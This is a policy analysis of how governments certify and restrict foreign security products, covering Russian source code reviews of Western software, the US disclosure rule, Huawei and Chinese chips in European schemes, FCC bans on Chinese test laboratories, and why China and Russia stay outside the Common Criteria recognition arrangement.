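Markov said he was required to report any vulnerabilities he found to the Russian government, but did so only after telling the developer and getting its permission. He could meet both conditions only if developers never refused. FSTEC confirmed his account in general terms, adding that laboratories inform foreign developers immediately and only then report vulnerabilities to the government's threat database.

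Even if every laboratory follows this procedure, the Russian government may know about a flaw on American military networks before the developer writes an update and customers install it. HPE's contracts did not require it to tell the Defense Information Systems Agency, which maintains those networks, about the review, and it had not done so.

The American agency had not requested its own source code review before buying ArcSight. For off-the-shelf software, it generally assesses the vendor's security standards instead. A Russian laboratory may therefore have studied ArcSight's code more closely than the American buyer had. In *Source Code Review for Thee... But Not For Me*, published on the legal blog Lawfare, Rosenzweig (2017) conceded that Russia's stated purpose sounded at least nominally reasonable.

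The Pentagon could not easily replace the product either. Its logistics agency had written in April 2017 that it could not consider competitors without overhauling its existing infrastructure.

A day after the article, the White House warned American technology companies about such reviews, Fortune (2017) reported. On 17 October, Democratic senator Jeanne Shaheen (2017) wrote to the defence secretary, James Mattis, that she was concerned about the code being disclosed to FSTEC. By the end of the month, McAfee had made a decision similar to Symantec's, according to Fortune (2017). HPE had meanwhile sold ArcSight to the British company Micro Focus, and the head of the ArcSight division said that no such reviews were taking place.

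### The American disclosure rule

American officials had told Reuters that they could warn companies but had no legal power to stop the reviews unless the technology had restricted military uses or the deal violated sanctions. Congress responded in August 2018 with section 1655 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. The section bars the Pentagon from buying information technology, industrial control systems or weapon systems from a company that has not disclosed foreign reviews, but it does not ban the reviews themselves.

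The Pentagon's proposed rule for applying the section (Federal Register, 2024) describes three disclosures. A company must report whether it has let any foreign government review code that it developed specially for the Pentagon, or is obliged to. For other products that the Pentagon uses or intends to use, it must report source code reviews by governments on a list that section 1654 of the act requires. It must also disclose certain export licences for products with custom code. The first two disclosures cover the period since August 2013, five years before the act.

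ArcSight was a commercial product, so only the second disclosure would have covered Echelon's review, and only if Russia was on the list. The review might also have gone undisclosed after the sale to Micro Focus, because the Pentagon's summary refers to what "the entity making the disclosure" has allowed, and HPE, not Micro Focus, had allowed the review.

If the defence secretary concludes that a disclosed review creates a risk to national security, he must take the measures he considers appropriate, and may attach binding conditions to the purchase. A company that has shown its code to a Russian laboratory can therefore still win an American contract, but the secretary now also judges whether the review was harmless.

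It is less certain that ArcSight was the reason for the law. Shaheen's letter shows the case had reached Congress ten months earlier. But *Six Years in the Making*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, traces section 1655 to concerns about Chinese government access to American technology. Both could have contributed, since China also sometimes asked for source code.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2018) told the Pentagon that several businesses were negotiating with foreign entities and needed to know how and when it would act on the law. The Pentagon published its proposed rule six years later, on 15 November 2024, and accepted comments until 14 January 2025. It is unclear whether a final rule has followed.

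The proposal covers off-the-shelf products and even very small purchases, but exempts open-source software. Contractors would have to keep their disclosures up to date and require the same of their subcontractors. The Pentagon expected the clause to apply to about 4,147 contractors a year, and estimated that there would be three times as many bidders. Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Defense Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) points out that foreign companies would face the same duties, because the proposal makes no distinction by location.

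### When a vendor withdraws its support

Russia tightened its terms at about the same time. FSTEC's Order No. 55 (2018), which took effect that August, regulates how the agency grants, suspends and ends certificates. It requires certification tests to take place at the laboratory's premises or at the applicant's or manufacturer's sites in Russia. On a literal reading, a review at a company site in Germany or the United States would no longer be enough.

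The order also requires the applicant to provide technical support, including security updates. An August 2021 amendment made this support a condition of certified status. A series-produced product counts as certified only if the maker produced it while the certificate was valid, it still meets the requirements, and the maker or applicant supports it.

Six months later Russia invaded Ukraine, and many Western companies stopped doing business with Russian customers. Slides published by ITSEC (2022) list companies that had announced a halt by 18 April, including Cisco, Fortinet, HPE, IBM, Microsoft and Trend Micro. The slides warn that vendors might refuse renewals, cut off technical support, or disable devices remotely. The Russian firewall maker Ideco, which had added to the list, stood to gain customers from such warnings, but the danger of losing support was real.

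FSTEC suspended certificates for foreign products that year. The order offers an obvious legal ground, since FSTEC must suspend a certificate if the end of support means the product may no longer meet the security requirements.

Suppose the American maker of a certified firewall stops supporting Russian customers in March. FSTEC suspends the certificate and sets a deadline of no more than 90 days for support to resume. During the suspension, the applicant must stop producing and selling the firewall. FSTEC restores the certificate if support resumes. Otherwise it terminates the certificate, possibly by early summer, and records the termination in the state register.

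A bank that bought the firewall the previous year still runs the software that the laboratory examined, so the laboratory's findings remain accurate. But if someone discovers a new flaw in May, the bank will receive no update, and leaving the certificate in force would give it false confidence. FSTEC therefore has a sound technical reason for the rule, even if the suspensions also suited Russian suppliers.

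The rule applies even when a foreign government prevents a vendor from supporting its product. If the US government forbids an American company to send updates to a Russian bank, the product loses its Russian certificate, just as it would if the company had chosen to stop.

Customers have little chance of keeping a foreign product certified themselves. An organisation that plans to use a product may apply to certify a single device or a batch if no identical series product has a certificate, and such certificates have no expiry date. But the organisation then becomes responsible for support, and it must submit a contract in which the software's owner grants it the rights to certify and support the product. A vendor that has left Russia is unlikely to sign such a contract.

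### The bans on foreign software

Russia favoured domestic technology well before the war. An interview in Realnoe Vremya, *The security of the state's critical infrastructure depends on the transition*, lists the main measures. A 2015 law gave registered Russian software priority in state purchasing, and a 2020 decree banned state purchases of certain foreign industrial products.

Two presidential decrees in 2022 went further. Decree No. 166 of 30 March concerns foreign software in general. *According to Law No. 223-FZ, it is impossible to purchase foreign software* (goszakupki.tatarstan.ru, 2022), a notice from Tatarstan's procurement authorities, states that the decree applies to customers that buy under the procurement law for state companies and similar organisations. Since 31 March 2022 they have needed official approval to buy foreign software, or services for it, for significant critical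 infrastructure. From 1 January 2025 they could no longer use such software there. Organisations with municipal participation were exempt.

Decree No. 250 of 1 May 2022 banned state bodies and a number of state companies from using security products from "unfriendly" states, starting in 2025, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin bans Russian state bodies from using data protection software* (2022). The ban also covers operators of critical infrastructure, which can be private companies, according to Nikolai Lyapichev's slides on security products (2024).

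The list of unfriendly states includes the United States, Canada, Britain, all EU members, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore. It covers fourteen of the eighteen states that now issue certificates under the Recognition Arrangement; the other four are India, Malaysia, Qatar and Turkey. China is not on the list either, so Decree No. 250 would not bar a Chinese firewall, although Decree No. 166 could still bar its use in a power station.

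The bans also affect certification, because since August 2021 Order No. 55 has ruled out certifying foreign security products whose use Russian law restricts or prohibits. A Western vendor that returned and resumed support would therefore probably be unable to get a new certificate, however well its product performed in the tests. In 2016 HPE could still satisfy Russian concerns about a foreign product by opening its code to inspection, but under the current rules the country of origin determines whether a product is eligible before a laboratory examines its code.

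Replacing foreign technology has taken longer than the deadlines suggest. In October 2025, nine months after the bans on use began, 35 per cent of critical infrastructure operators were short of money to move to trusted Russian combined hardware and software systems, according to Anti-Malware.ru's *35% субъектов КИИ столкнулись с нехваткой средств при переходе на ПАКи* (2025). Russian industrial control systems and business management software were still less capable than foreign ones, so some companies lowered their performance requirements or reorganised their processes. Experts cited in the article thought the transition could succeed by 2029.

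The replacement of foreign security products is probably further along, because Russian companies already offer certified alternatives to many of them. UserGate's certified event monitoring system, for example, is the same kind of product as ArcSight.

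## How the arrangement's members treat Chinese and Russian products and laboratories

Members of the Recognition Arrangement allow Chinese companies to seek certification, whereas Russia now rules out most Western security products because of their origin. A Chinese company can hire a laboratory in the Netherlands or Spain, and if its product passes, thirty-six governments accept the certificate within the usual limits. However, some of these governments restrict what Chinese companies may sell, and the United States has begun to reject test results from laboratories in China.

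### A Chinese chip in a Dutch laboratory

In April 2020 the Dutch scheme certified the CIU9872B_01 C13, a security chip intended mainly for banking and finance, at EAL5 with two additions. CEC Huada Electronic Design, a Beijing company, developed the chip and sponsored the evaluation. Brightsight, a commercial laboratory in Delft, carried it out. TÜV Rheinland Nederland, a private company that runs the Dutch certification body in cooperation with the interior ministry, issued the certificate.

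One addition is the vulnerability analysis normally required at EAL6, which covers attacks by highly capable attackers. According to Albertsen's *Certification Report CIU9872B_01 C13* (2020), the evaluators reviewed the chip's implementation for weaknesses, so CEC Huada had to show a European laboratory material that most vendors guard closely. The evaluators then ran 13 penetration tests. In five, they disturbed the chip while it was running, which can cause errors that expose a key. In six, they looked for information leaking through side effects of the chip's calculations, such as power consumption. The other two checked the sensors and the random number generator.

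Albertsen puts the time spent on these tests at about 190 days. CNITSEC's reference time for an entire EAL5 evaluation is 120 working days, but the two are hard to compare because the Dutch figure may be the combined days of several testers.

Brightsight did nearly all of its own testing in Delft, with its own tools. Because a Chinese company wanted a European certificate for the chip, the laboratory also audited the five sites that develop and produce it, all in China. Two of the sites, in Beijing and Shanghai, belong to the chip manufacturer SMIC.

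The evaluators found no exploitable vulnerabilities, provided that users follow the guidance strictly. Some of the samples they tested were not the final version of the chip, so the laboratory had to justify why the results still applied.

CEC Huada made no security claims for the Chinese cryptographic algorithms the chip supports, SM2, SM3 and SM4, and the evaluators did not rate them. The company also made no claims for AES, the most widely used international cipher, so the omission need not reflect distrust of Chinese encryption. But a Chinese bank that relies on SM4 cannot tell from the Dutch certificate how well the chip protects it, and would have to look to a Chinese evaluation.

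Members of the Recognition Arrangement recognize the chip's evaluation result only up to EAL2, because its protection profile, registered in Germany, is not a collaborative one. The SOG-IS agreement covers recognition above EAL4 in certain technical fields, including smart cards.

The certificate covers only version C13. Norway's certification body, SERTIT (2017), had certified the C12 at EAL5 with the same additions, also based on Brightsight's work. Later in 2020, TÜV Rheinland Nederland certified the C14 at EAL6 with one addition. The C13's certificate ran until April 2025, according to sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, part of a website that collects data on Common Criteria certificates. Albertsen advises customers to decide for themselves when the chip needs another assessment, since methods of attack improve.

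Other Chinese chip designers have done the same. Spain certified a chip from the company TMC at EAL5 with additions after a seven-month evaluation, according to Applus+, the laboratory that carried it out. Applus+ has an interest in advertising the result, but the Spanish certification body had to approve it.

### Huawei's certificates and the limits on its equipment

Huawei has obtained certificates in Italy and Spain. The Spanish certificate covers two series of routers, the NE40E and the NetEngine 8000, running software version V800R012C00SPC300. It is valid from 15 July 2022 to 15 July 2027, sec-certs reports. Spain's certification body, which issued it, is part of the country's national intelligence centre.

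In the United States, a company would need authorisation under the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates equipment that emits radio signals, before it could import or market the same router. The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of products that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. It can add a product only on the basis of findings by Congress, the Department of Commerce or national security agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, according to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025). In November 2022 the FCC prohibited new authorisations for equipment on the list.

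The list includes the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, according to *US agency votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The FCC banned imports of further equipment from both companies in June 2026. In July it voted to bar sales of devices containing key hardware from Chinese companies considered a security risk, even if another company makes the device.

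The United States has agreed to recognise Spain's certificate for Huawei's routers, up to EAL2, but the FCC refuses to authorise Huawei's listed equipment. The United States can therefore keep the routers off its market without declaring the Spanish evaluation wrong.

European governments have been less consistent. In 2020 the EU's voluntary "5G Security Toolbox" recommended caution towards certain telecommunications suppliers. Mondaq's *From Cybersecurity To Supply Chain Sovereignty In CSA2* reports that, by most accounts, fewer than half of the member states acted on the recommendations. A Huawei product could therefore be certified by one European state and restricted in another, even though both belonged to the same recognition agreements.

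### Judging the product and judging its maker

A certificate and a ban can both be justified, because evaluators examine a product, while the government that imposes a ban is usually worried about the company behind it. Suppose Huawei released a new version of its router software in August 2022, a month after the Spanish certificate. The evaluators would not have seen it. If the Chinese government had ordered Huawei to add a hidden function, the new version would be the natural place to put it. A properly designed router would check that the update came from Huawei and install it.

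In March 2022, about three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) advised users to replace antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. Antivirus software has extensive permissions on a computer and stays in contact with its maker's servers to receive updates. The BSI argued that a Russian company could attack its customers' systems itself, be forced to do so, or be used to attack them without its knowledge. Kaspersky objected that the decision was political and had no technical basis.

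The BSI had not identified a specific flaw in the software, and its argument did not depend on one. The agency also issues Common Criteria certificates, which rest on technical evidence about a particular version of a product. An evaluation of Kaspersky's software could have shown that the update mechanism accepted only genuine updates from Kaspersky, but not what Kaspersky would do under pressure from the Russian government.

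SMIC is a similar case. Brightsight audited its factories for the Dutch certificate, and the evaluation ended in a pass on every requirement. Congress nevertheless prohibited government agencies from buying electronic products that use SMIC's semiconductors, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023. An auditor can check who has access to a production line and how the factory keeps designs confidential, but Congress was concerned with the company's place in the Chinese state and economy.

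The European Commission's January 2026 proposal for a new Cybersecurity Act contains mainly non-technical criteria for judging a country. According to CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism*, they include laws or practices on reporting vulnerabilities in advance, a lack of legal remedies, and hackers whom the state supports or tolerates. The first criterion could count against Russia, where FSTEC requires makers of certified products to report flaws to it, so a maker's compliance with the Russian scheme might make EU officials suspicious of its product.

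Governments can also abuse this reasoning by banning foreign products to protect domestic suppliers, citing a security risk that is real in principle but hard to measure. A vendor can answer a technical complaint by fixing the product, but it cannot easily prove that it would resist an order its government has not yet given. The Chinese directive against American and Israeli security software relied on the same suspicion, and the vendors it targeted had no better way to refute it.

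### The British centre for Huawei's code

Britain tried to reduce its doubts about Huawei by examining the company's products far more extensively than a Common Criteria laboratory would. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in November 2010 to examine products meant for British telephone networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but its staff held British security clearances, and British intelligence officials guided their technical work. The staff had access to source code and could study successive versions of a product over several years.

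The centre had an obvious weakness, since Huawei employed the people who looked for faults in its products. In 2014 the government created an oversight board with members from the civil service, the telecommunications industry and Huawei. Outside auditors also checked each year whether the centre was independent enough of Huawei's headquarters.

The board's reports were fairly reassuring for the first few years, but in 2018 it said it could give only limited assurance that the risks to national security were under control. Its harsher report of March 2019 said that the centre had found serious and systematic defects in how Huawei developed software, and that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems raised a year earlier. In the software of one mobile base station, for example, the reviewers found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library.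 When someone discovers a flaw in such a library, the maker has to find and replace every affected copy.

The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects, which looked like poor engineering. Its judgment is useful evidence because the reviewers had years of access and a strong interest in finding deliberate back doors. But software with so many mistakes has many places to hide a back door, and Chinese intelligence services could also exploit flaws they had not planted.

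Network operators install a machine-readable program that the manufacturer has built from source code. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that the centre could not even be confident that the code it examined was the code used to build the software running in British networks. A reviewer can check this by building the program independently and comparing the result with the manufacturer's version, but the comparison works only if the same code reliably produces the same program. The British reviewers tried for several years to get Huawei to make such comparisons possible across its products. FSTEC addresses part of the same problem by requiring checksums of source files and installation files.

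In July 2020 the British government told operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that a change in American export controls had made it harder for Huawei to obtain the chips it had been using. British officials expected the company to switch to less familiar components and doubted that they could still manage the risk. Britain had learned about Huawei's software in detail through ten years of source code review, but that review could not protect the country from a change in Huawei's chip supply.

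The centre was still worth having, because without it British officials would have known much less about the defects and operators would have had less information for protecting their networks. It also had an advantage over the Russian reviews of Western software, because inspectors could return to the same company each year and check whether it had kept its promises. Their finding that the company had not fixed the problems was arguably more informative than the discovery of any single flaw.

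### European certificates and the proposal to withhold them

The EU has created a common certification scheme, EUCC, based on the Common Criteria. China complained about the draft rules in the WTO committee on technical barriers to trade in November 2023. The committee's list for that meeting, *New Specific Trade Concerns*, names no other member in support. The entry does not give China's reasons, but Chinese chip and network equipment companies rely on European certificates, so China had a practical interest in the scheme's conditions.

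Western WTO members had been complaining about China's rules for much longer. The same list shows that they had raised China's Cybersecurity Law at 21 earlier meetings and its encryption law at 20. China had also complained twice before about a separate European proposal for security requirements on products with digital elements.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (January 2026) would replace the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 and combine certification with rules on risky suppliers. The European Parliament summarises the supplier rules as a framework for 18 critical sectors, with compulsory measures to reduce mobile networks' dependence on high-risk suppliers from outside the EU.

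Under the January text, a Chinese router company could have lost access to certification in three steps. The Commission would first designate China as a country that posed cybersecurity concerns. It would then look for suppliers based in China or controlled from there and place them on a list of high-risk suppliers. According to Mondaq, a listed company could no longer obtain a European cybersecurity certificate, and the authorities would have to withdraw any it already held. The bar would apply only to listed suppliers, not automatically to every company from a designated country, although CMS expects that such companies would generally be listed.

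The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2026) would also bar high-risk suppliers from assessing products for certification.

At present, a buyer who finds no certificate for a router knows that the maker did not apply, has not finished the evaluation, or failed it. Under the proposal, the router might also have been ineligible because of who made it, regardless of how it would have done in the tests. Russia already applies a comparable rule to foreign security products. The proposal's effect on Huawei's existing routers is less clear, because Spain certified them under its national scheme, which a rule on European certificates might not cover.

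The European Commission proposed giving mobile operators 36 months to remove equipment from high-risk suppliers. EU governments soon asked for a more flexible deadline that took account of the level of risk and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers from 5G networks*.

Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks*, reported that by December the EU had dropped its plan for a power to designate whole countries. The Russian technology site iXBT, citing Politico, attributed the decision to fears that China would retaliate with trade restrictions. The EU still wants to judge individual companies, and the Commission continues to press for the removal of Huawei equipment from important networks. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who works on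 the law, warned that the EU would lose geopolitical influence if it did not even name higher-risk countries.

The law has not yet passed, and it is uncertain whether the bar on certificates will survive. If the designation of countries is dropped, Chinese companies would not be barred because of their nationality alone. But if the bar remains for individual high-risk suppliers, Huawei could still lose access to European certificates.

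### The American rule on test laboratories

The United States has also turned against the laboratories themselves, in a dispute over the FCC's approval of electronic devices rather than the Common Criteria. Laboratories measure a phone's radio signals and check, for example, whether it interferes with other equipment, stays within radiation limits and works with hearing aids. A certification body then reviews the test report and decides whether to authorise the device. Until 2015 the FCC accepted such tests only from laboratories in the United States or in countries with a mutual recognition agreement. It then opened the system to other countries, and by May 2025 laboratories in China tested about 75 per cent of certified devices.

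These Chinese laboratories had passed technical checks and held accreditation from American organisations. Under the FCC's rules, however, accreditation covers only a laboratory's competence. The FCC noted in its 2025 order that accreditation bodies do not consider national security or the other aspects of trustworthiness that concerned it.

On 22 May 2025 the FCC added a condition that it will not recognise a laboratory, certification body or accreditation body that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs, wherever the laboratory is located. An entity counts as an owner if it holds at least 10 per cent of the shares or votes. Prohibited entities include companies on the Covered List and on several American lists of sanctioned or military-linked companies, as well as foreign adversaries named by the Department of Commerce, which include China and Russia. A laboratory in Germany could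 therefore lose recognition if a Chinese state company bought 10 per cent of it. Laboratories must certify that they meet the condition and disclose every owner with 5 per cent or more.

The FCC first used the rule in September 2025. It opened proceedings against seven laboratories and let the recognition of four others lapse, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Withdraws Recognition from Chinese Labs* (2025). FCC chairman Brendan Carr said in the commission's announcement that foreign adversary governments should not own and control the laboratories that test devices for the American market. The laboratories had assured the commission that they posed no threat.

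Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Withdraws Four Product Test Lab Approvals Citing Control by 'Foreign Adversary'* reports that four more laboratories in China later lost recognition. One was TUV Rheinland/CCIC, whose name suggests a link with the German testing group behind the Dutch certification body. The well-known European name evidently did not outweigh the Chinese control that the FCC believed it had found. The FCC (2026) reports that it had withdrawn or denied recognition in 23 cases by 30 April 2026.

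The commission gives several reasons for its distrust. A laboratory sees confidential details of a new device, often months before it goes on sale, and could pass them to a competitor or an intelligence service. It might also help prohibited equipment enter the American market. The FCC (2026) adds that it can compel an American laboratory to answer its questions, whereas some foreign companies have used the rules on serving legal documents abroad to avoid responsibility for repeated violations.

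American companies made similar arguments in 2008, when they objected to showing their products to Chinese laboratories with links to the government. The fear of theft is plausible in both cases. But many of the devices tested in China are also made there, so Chinese companies and officials may have other ways to obtain the same information. Avoiding tests in China protects a design best when the manufacturer also makes the product elsewhere.

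The FCC also sought reciprocity. In April 2026 it created a faster procedure for certain devices with new technology if a laboratory in the United States or a country with a suitable agreement had tested them. It said it wanted to encourage domestic testing and give other countries a reason to accept American laboratories. In 2024, American laboratories tested only 3.6 per cent of approved devices, and laboratories in countries with mutual recognition agreements tested another 12.5 per cent.

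On 29 October 2026 the commission voted to stop recognising laboratories and certification bodies in China and other countries that do not give American laboratories the same treatment, with effect from December 2028. The Straits Times quotes Carr's figure that laboratories in China tested 82 per cent of electronics in 2025, so manufacturers have about two years to move most of this work. The earlier rule seems not to have reduced the Chinese share, though it was in force for only part of 2025.

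The new rule is much broader than the 2025 rule, which let a private laboratory in Shenzhen keep its recognition if no prohibited entity owned or controlled it. From December 2028, such a laboratory will lose its recognition because of its location, even if its owner is European or American. China could presumably restore access by signing a mutual recognition agreement, but the 2025 rule would still exclude laboratories under Chinese state control.

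## Explanations for the lack of recognition, tested on the cases

Neither China nor Russia has published its reasons for staying outside the Recognition Arrangement, and there is no known record of either applying. Five explanations seem plausible. The members may distrust evaluators with ties to intelligence services. China and Russia may want to protect their own industries, or to keep their cryptography and evaluation methods secret. They may expect an application to be vetoed, since every member has to consent. Or they may have little to gain from joining. These explanations predict different members, so it helps to look first at members that are on bad terms with one another.

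### Rivals inside the arrangement

India and Pakistan have fought several wars, yet both are members of the arrangement. India has issued certificates since September 2013. According to Onmanorama's *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)* (2026), it also chairs the board that manages the arrangement's technical work, from April 2026 to April 2028. Pakistan recognises certificates but does not issue them, so its defence ministry, at least formally, accepts the findings of an Indian government office.

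In practice, Pakistan tries to keep Indian security products out. In a 2023 advisory, *Use of Indian Origin Products & Services by Pakistani Industry*, Pakistan's Cabinet Division called them a "constant, concealed and force multiplier threat" to critical systems, including banks. Its reasons, given in the longer extract in The Friday Times' *Govt warns fintechs of using Indian origin AI softwares services*, are that the products might contain back doors and that India might gain direct access to Pakistani networks. Another advisory, reported by the news site ProPakistani, also covers products from Israel, which is another member of the arrangement, and tells federal departments not to buy hardware from either country. In *Deployment of Cloud Technology Products in Pakistan*, Pakistan's National CERT, the government's computer emergency team, named the Indian software company Zoho as an example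 of a high risk.

These warnings concern where a product was made, not where it was certified. They would cover an Indian firewall with a German certificate but not an American firewall tested by an Indian laboratory. Pakistan can therefore honour its commitment to recognise Indian certificates and still refuse nearly everything India makes. No Pakistani agency is known to have relied on an Indian certificate, although agencies rarely publish such decisions.

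Greece and Turkey are a milder case, since both belong to NATO. Turkey issues certificates, while Greece only recognises them. Here too, no Greek buyer is known to have relied on a Turkish certificate. Cyprus, which Turkey does not recognise as a state, also agreed to accept Turkish certificates when it joined the arrangement in 2025.

These pairs show that hostile states can belong to the same arrangement. But because at most one state in each pair issues certificates, they are weak evidence that two hostile states would rely on each other's evaluators.

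### Distrust of evaluators tied to intelligence services

Canada and Spain issue certificates despite their schemes' ties to intelligence services, so the explanation has to be narrowed to say that members tolerate such ties in friendly states but not in China or Russia. This fits several of the disputes, including Symantec's refusal to use certain laboratories and the FCC's rule against laboratories under Chinese state control.

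This explanation fits China better than Russia, because CNITSEC does its own testing and reportedly belongs to the Ministry of State Security. In Russia, FSTEC relies on outside laboratories, and the FSB's formal role is in encryption.

But a state can join as a consuming member, which doesn't require other members to trust its evaluators. The existing members could have admitted China and Russia on the same terms as Pakistan without accepting any Chinese or Russian test results. Distrust of CNITSEC would explain why members might refuse to let China issue certificates, but China never reached the stage where they had to decide that.

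Russia's and China's own distrust of foreign suppliers explains more. Russia's search for undeclared capabilities reflects suspicion of these suppliers and their governments, which a German EAL2 certificate does little to settle. China's reported directive against American and Israeli security software rests on a similar fear. A government that distrusts a product's maker gains little from a foreign evaluation, particularly one done in a country allied with the maker's.

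### Protection of domestic industry

If protectionism explains the lack of recognition, we would expect a state to exclude foreign products even when they would pass its tests, especially where it has domestic suppliers to protect. There is a good deal of evidence for this in China, from the certification plan of 2007 to CNITSEC's 2023 list of approved processors.

The Russian record is less consistent. Western companies were the first to obtain certificates under FSTEC's new profiles, and reviews of Western source code became more frequent in the years before 2017. A government mainly interested in protecting local firms would probably not have made its scheme so useful to their competitors. Preferences for Russian software began in 2015 and became bans on foreign software in 2022. By then, Russia had been outside the arrangement for two decades.

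Recognition would also restrict a protectionist state less than this explanation implies. A member promises not to demand a second evaluation, but not to buy the product. The United States keeps out Huawei routers that Spain has certified, and Pakistan does much the same with Indian products. If China had joined as a consuming member, it would have lost the compulsory Chinese test as a means of protection but could have kept the others, such as purchasing rules that favour Chinese firewalls.

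### Secrecy about cryptography and methods

States with secrets to hide will probably avoid inspections by foreign certifiers, publish little about how they evaluate products, and cooperate more readily where no encryption is involved.

Russia fits this description fairly well, since the public text of FSTEC's trust levels covers only the lower three and the FSB handles encryption separately. China fits it less well. Its standard and evaluation method are identical to the international texts, CNITSEC has published its procedure in some detail, and a Beijing company let a Dutch laboratory examine a chip that runs Chinese encryption algorithms. The encryption regulator has been much more restrictive, but it could have stayed outside any agreement CNITSEC signed.

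Existing members also have secrets, and the arrangement lets them sanitise documents and exempts classified uses. Secrecy cannot explain why China and Russia have not joined as consuming members, since only issuing members undergo inspection.

### The consent of every member

The arrangement has admitted pairs of rivals, although one would expect its unanimity rule to lead to rejected applications, or at least to make such pairs very rare. Cyprus joined while Turkey was a member, so Turkey must have consented or at least not objected. This was easy for Turkey to accept, because Cyprus took on a duty to recognise Turkish certificates and Turkey took on no duty in return. India and Pakistan also both joined.

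The unanimity requirement is now probably enough to keep Russia out, since it is very hard to imagine Ukraine agreeing to admit it during or soon after the war. But Ukraine's opposition doesn't explain Russia's absence during the arrangement's first 25 years, when Ukraine had no vote.

The possibility of a veto can deter a government from applying, since it may expect an embarrassing refusal. This explanation is difficult to test. In China's case, the European discussions of 2010 count somewhat against it, as does the American suggestion in 2008 that the two countries talk about the arrangement's role. Neither shows that every member would have agreed, but China had some reason to think an approach would be considered.

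### Little to gain

Joining the arrangement benefits a state less if its exporters can get recognised certificates elsewhere and its own agencies want more than the arrangement covers. Both are true of China, whose exporters already use European laboratories. Membership would have brought these exporters nothing new until China could issue certificates itself, which can take years. Qatar, for example, joined in 2015 and began issuing certificates in 2023, after Indian and Malaysian certifiers had audited its scheme, according to Gulf Times' *Qatar obtains cybersecurity certification from CCRA*.

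Russia would have gained even less as a buyer, because FSTEC's most popular protection class already exceeded the arrangement's usual limit. The loss to Russian exporters is less clear, because there is little evidence on how many wanted certificates for foreign markets.

If the gains from joining were too small for China, it is not obvious why they were large enough for India. India is a large country with its own laboratories and an independent foreign policy, and its companies could also have gone to Europe for certificates. It nevertheless joined, qualified to issue certificates, and now leads the arrangement's technical board. Smaller members such as Bangladesh and Ethiopia are easier to explain, because recognition lets them use other countries' evaluations without paying to build a scheme.

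China and Russia may differ from India in having had more to lose by joining. Both use their schemes to examine foreign products for themselves, so promising not to re-examine a product would have defeated part of the schemes' purpose. Small gains from joining would not have outweighed that loss. This is an inference from how the schemes work, and neither government has put it in these terms.

| Explanation | What it predicts | China | Russia | Strongest objection |
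|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of evaluators tied to intelligence services | Members exclude schemes close to such services | Partly fits, given CNITSEC's reported ministry | Fits less well outside encryption | Consuming members' evaluators need no trust |
| Protection of domestic industry | Foreign products lose access even if they would pass | Fits since 2007 | Fits mainly since 2015 | A member can recognise a certificate and refuse the product |
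| Secrecy | Evaluation methods and encryption stay closed to visitors | Fits encryption only | Fits fairly well | Consuming members face no inspection |
| Consent of every member | Rejected applications, few rivals among the members | No known application | Probably decisive since 2025 | Turkey let Cyprus in |
| Little to gain | States with other routes and stricter demands stay out | Fits well | Fits well for buyers | India joined and issues certificates |

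The small gains from joining and the wish to examine foreign products at home largely explain why China and Russia have stayed outside the arrangement. Protectionism explains more in China's case, where it was visible from the start. The war has since made Russia's original reasons almost irrelevant, because a Russian government that wanted to join would now need Ukraine's vote.

### The aviation agreement between the United States and China

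The United States and China do accept some of each other's official findings about aircraft safety. In October 2005 they signed the *Agreement for Promotion of Aviation Safety*, published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under the agreement, the FAA and the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) would first study each other's standards and systems. If they found them "sufficiently equivalent or compatible" in some field, they would write procedures for accepting each other's findings in that field.

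The United States and China already had a narrower arrangement. In guidance for American exporters, FAA (2010) describes airworthiness certification as "reciprocally accepted" between the two countries. The broader procedures took until 2017, partly because of the ARJ21, a regional jet from the Chinese state company Comac. The FAA used the jet to observe the Chinese regulator, the CAAC, in a shadow certification much like the one that new issuing members of the Recognition Arrangement go through. FlightGlobal reported that Comac could apply for American certification if the CAAC passed.

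Govindasamy and Miller of Reuters report that the shadowing began in 2010, the regulators fell out over technical and bureaucratic matters in 2014, and the process ended in early 2015. People close to Comac suspected the FAA of delaying partly for political and economic reasons. The two sides still reached an agreement in 2017, which suggests that a bad experience of joint inspection does not necessarily prevent an agreement when both sides want one.

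The FAA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017) cover civil aeroplanes, helicopters, balloons, engines, propellers and parts. Under the procedures, a Chinese inspector's finding on whether a component meets American rules has "the same validity" as one by the FAA. If the two regulators disagree about what a rule means, the regulator that issued the rule decides. The procedures normally exclude products meant only for public use, such as government aircraft.

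In practice the FAA decides how much to rely on the Chinese finding. FAA (2018) explains the three possibilities in a set of questions and answers:

- For some items, such as certain replacement parts, the importing regulator accepts the other's approval as it stands.
- Under streamlined validation, it issues its own approval without a technical review, within 35 working days of receiving complete papers and payment.
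- Under technical validation, it examines the design itself, fully if the product is the first of its kind from that country and otherwise only on selected points.

A Chinese airliner would gain little from the easier routes. *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building* (2017) listed the subjects the FAA would still examine itself. For large aeroplanes, these included every rule on flight characteristics and electrical wiring, and most of the rules on design, engines and equipment. The FAA would also fully review the first Chinese helicopter, engine or propeller. The list may have become shorter since, but in 2017 the FAA had agreed to the principle of equal validity while keeping most of the important airliner subjects for its own review.

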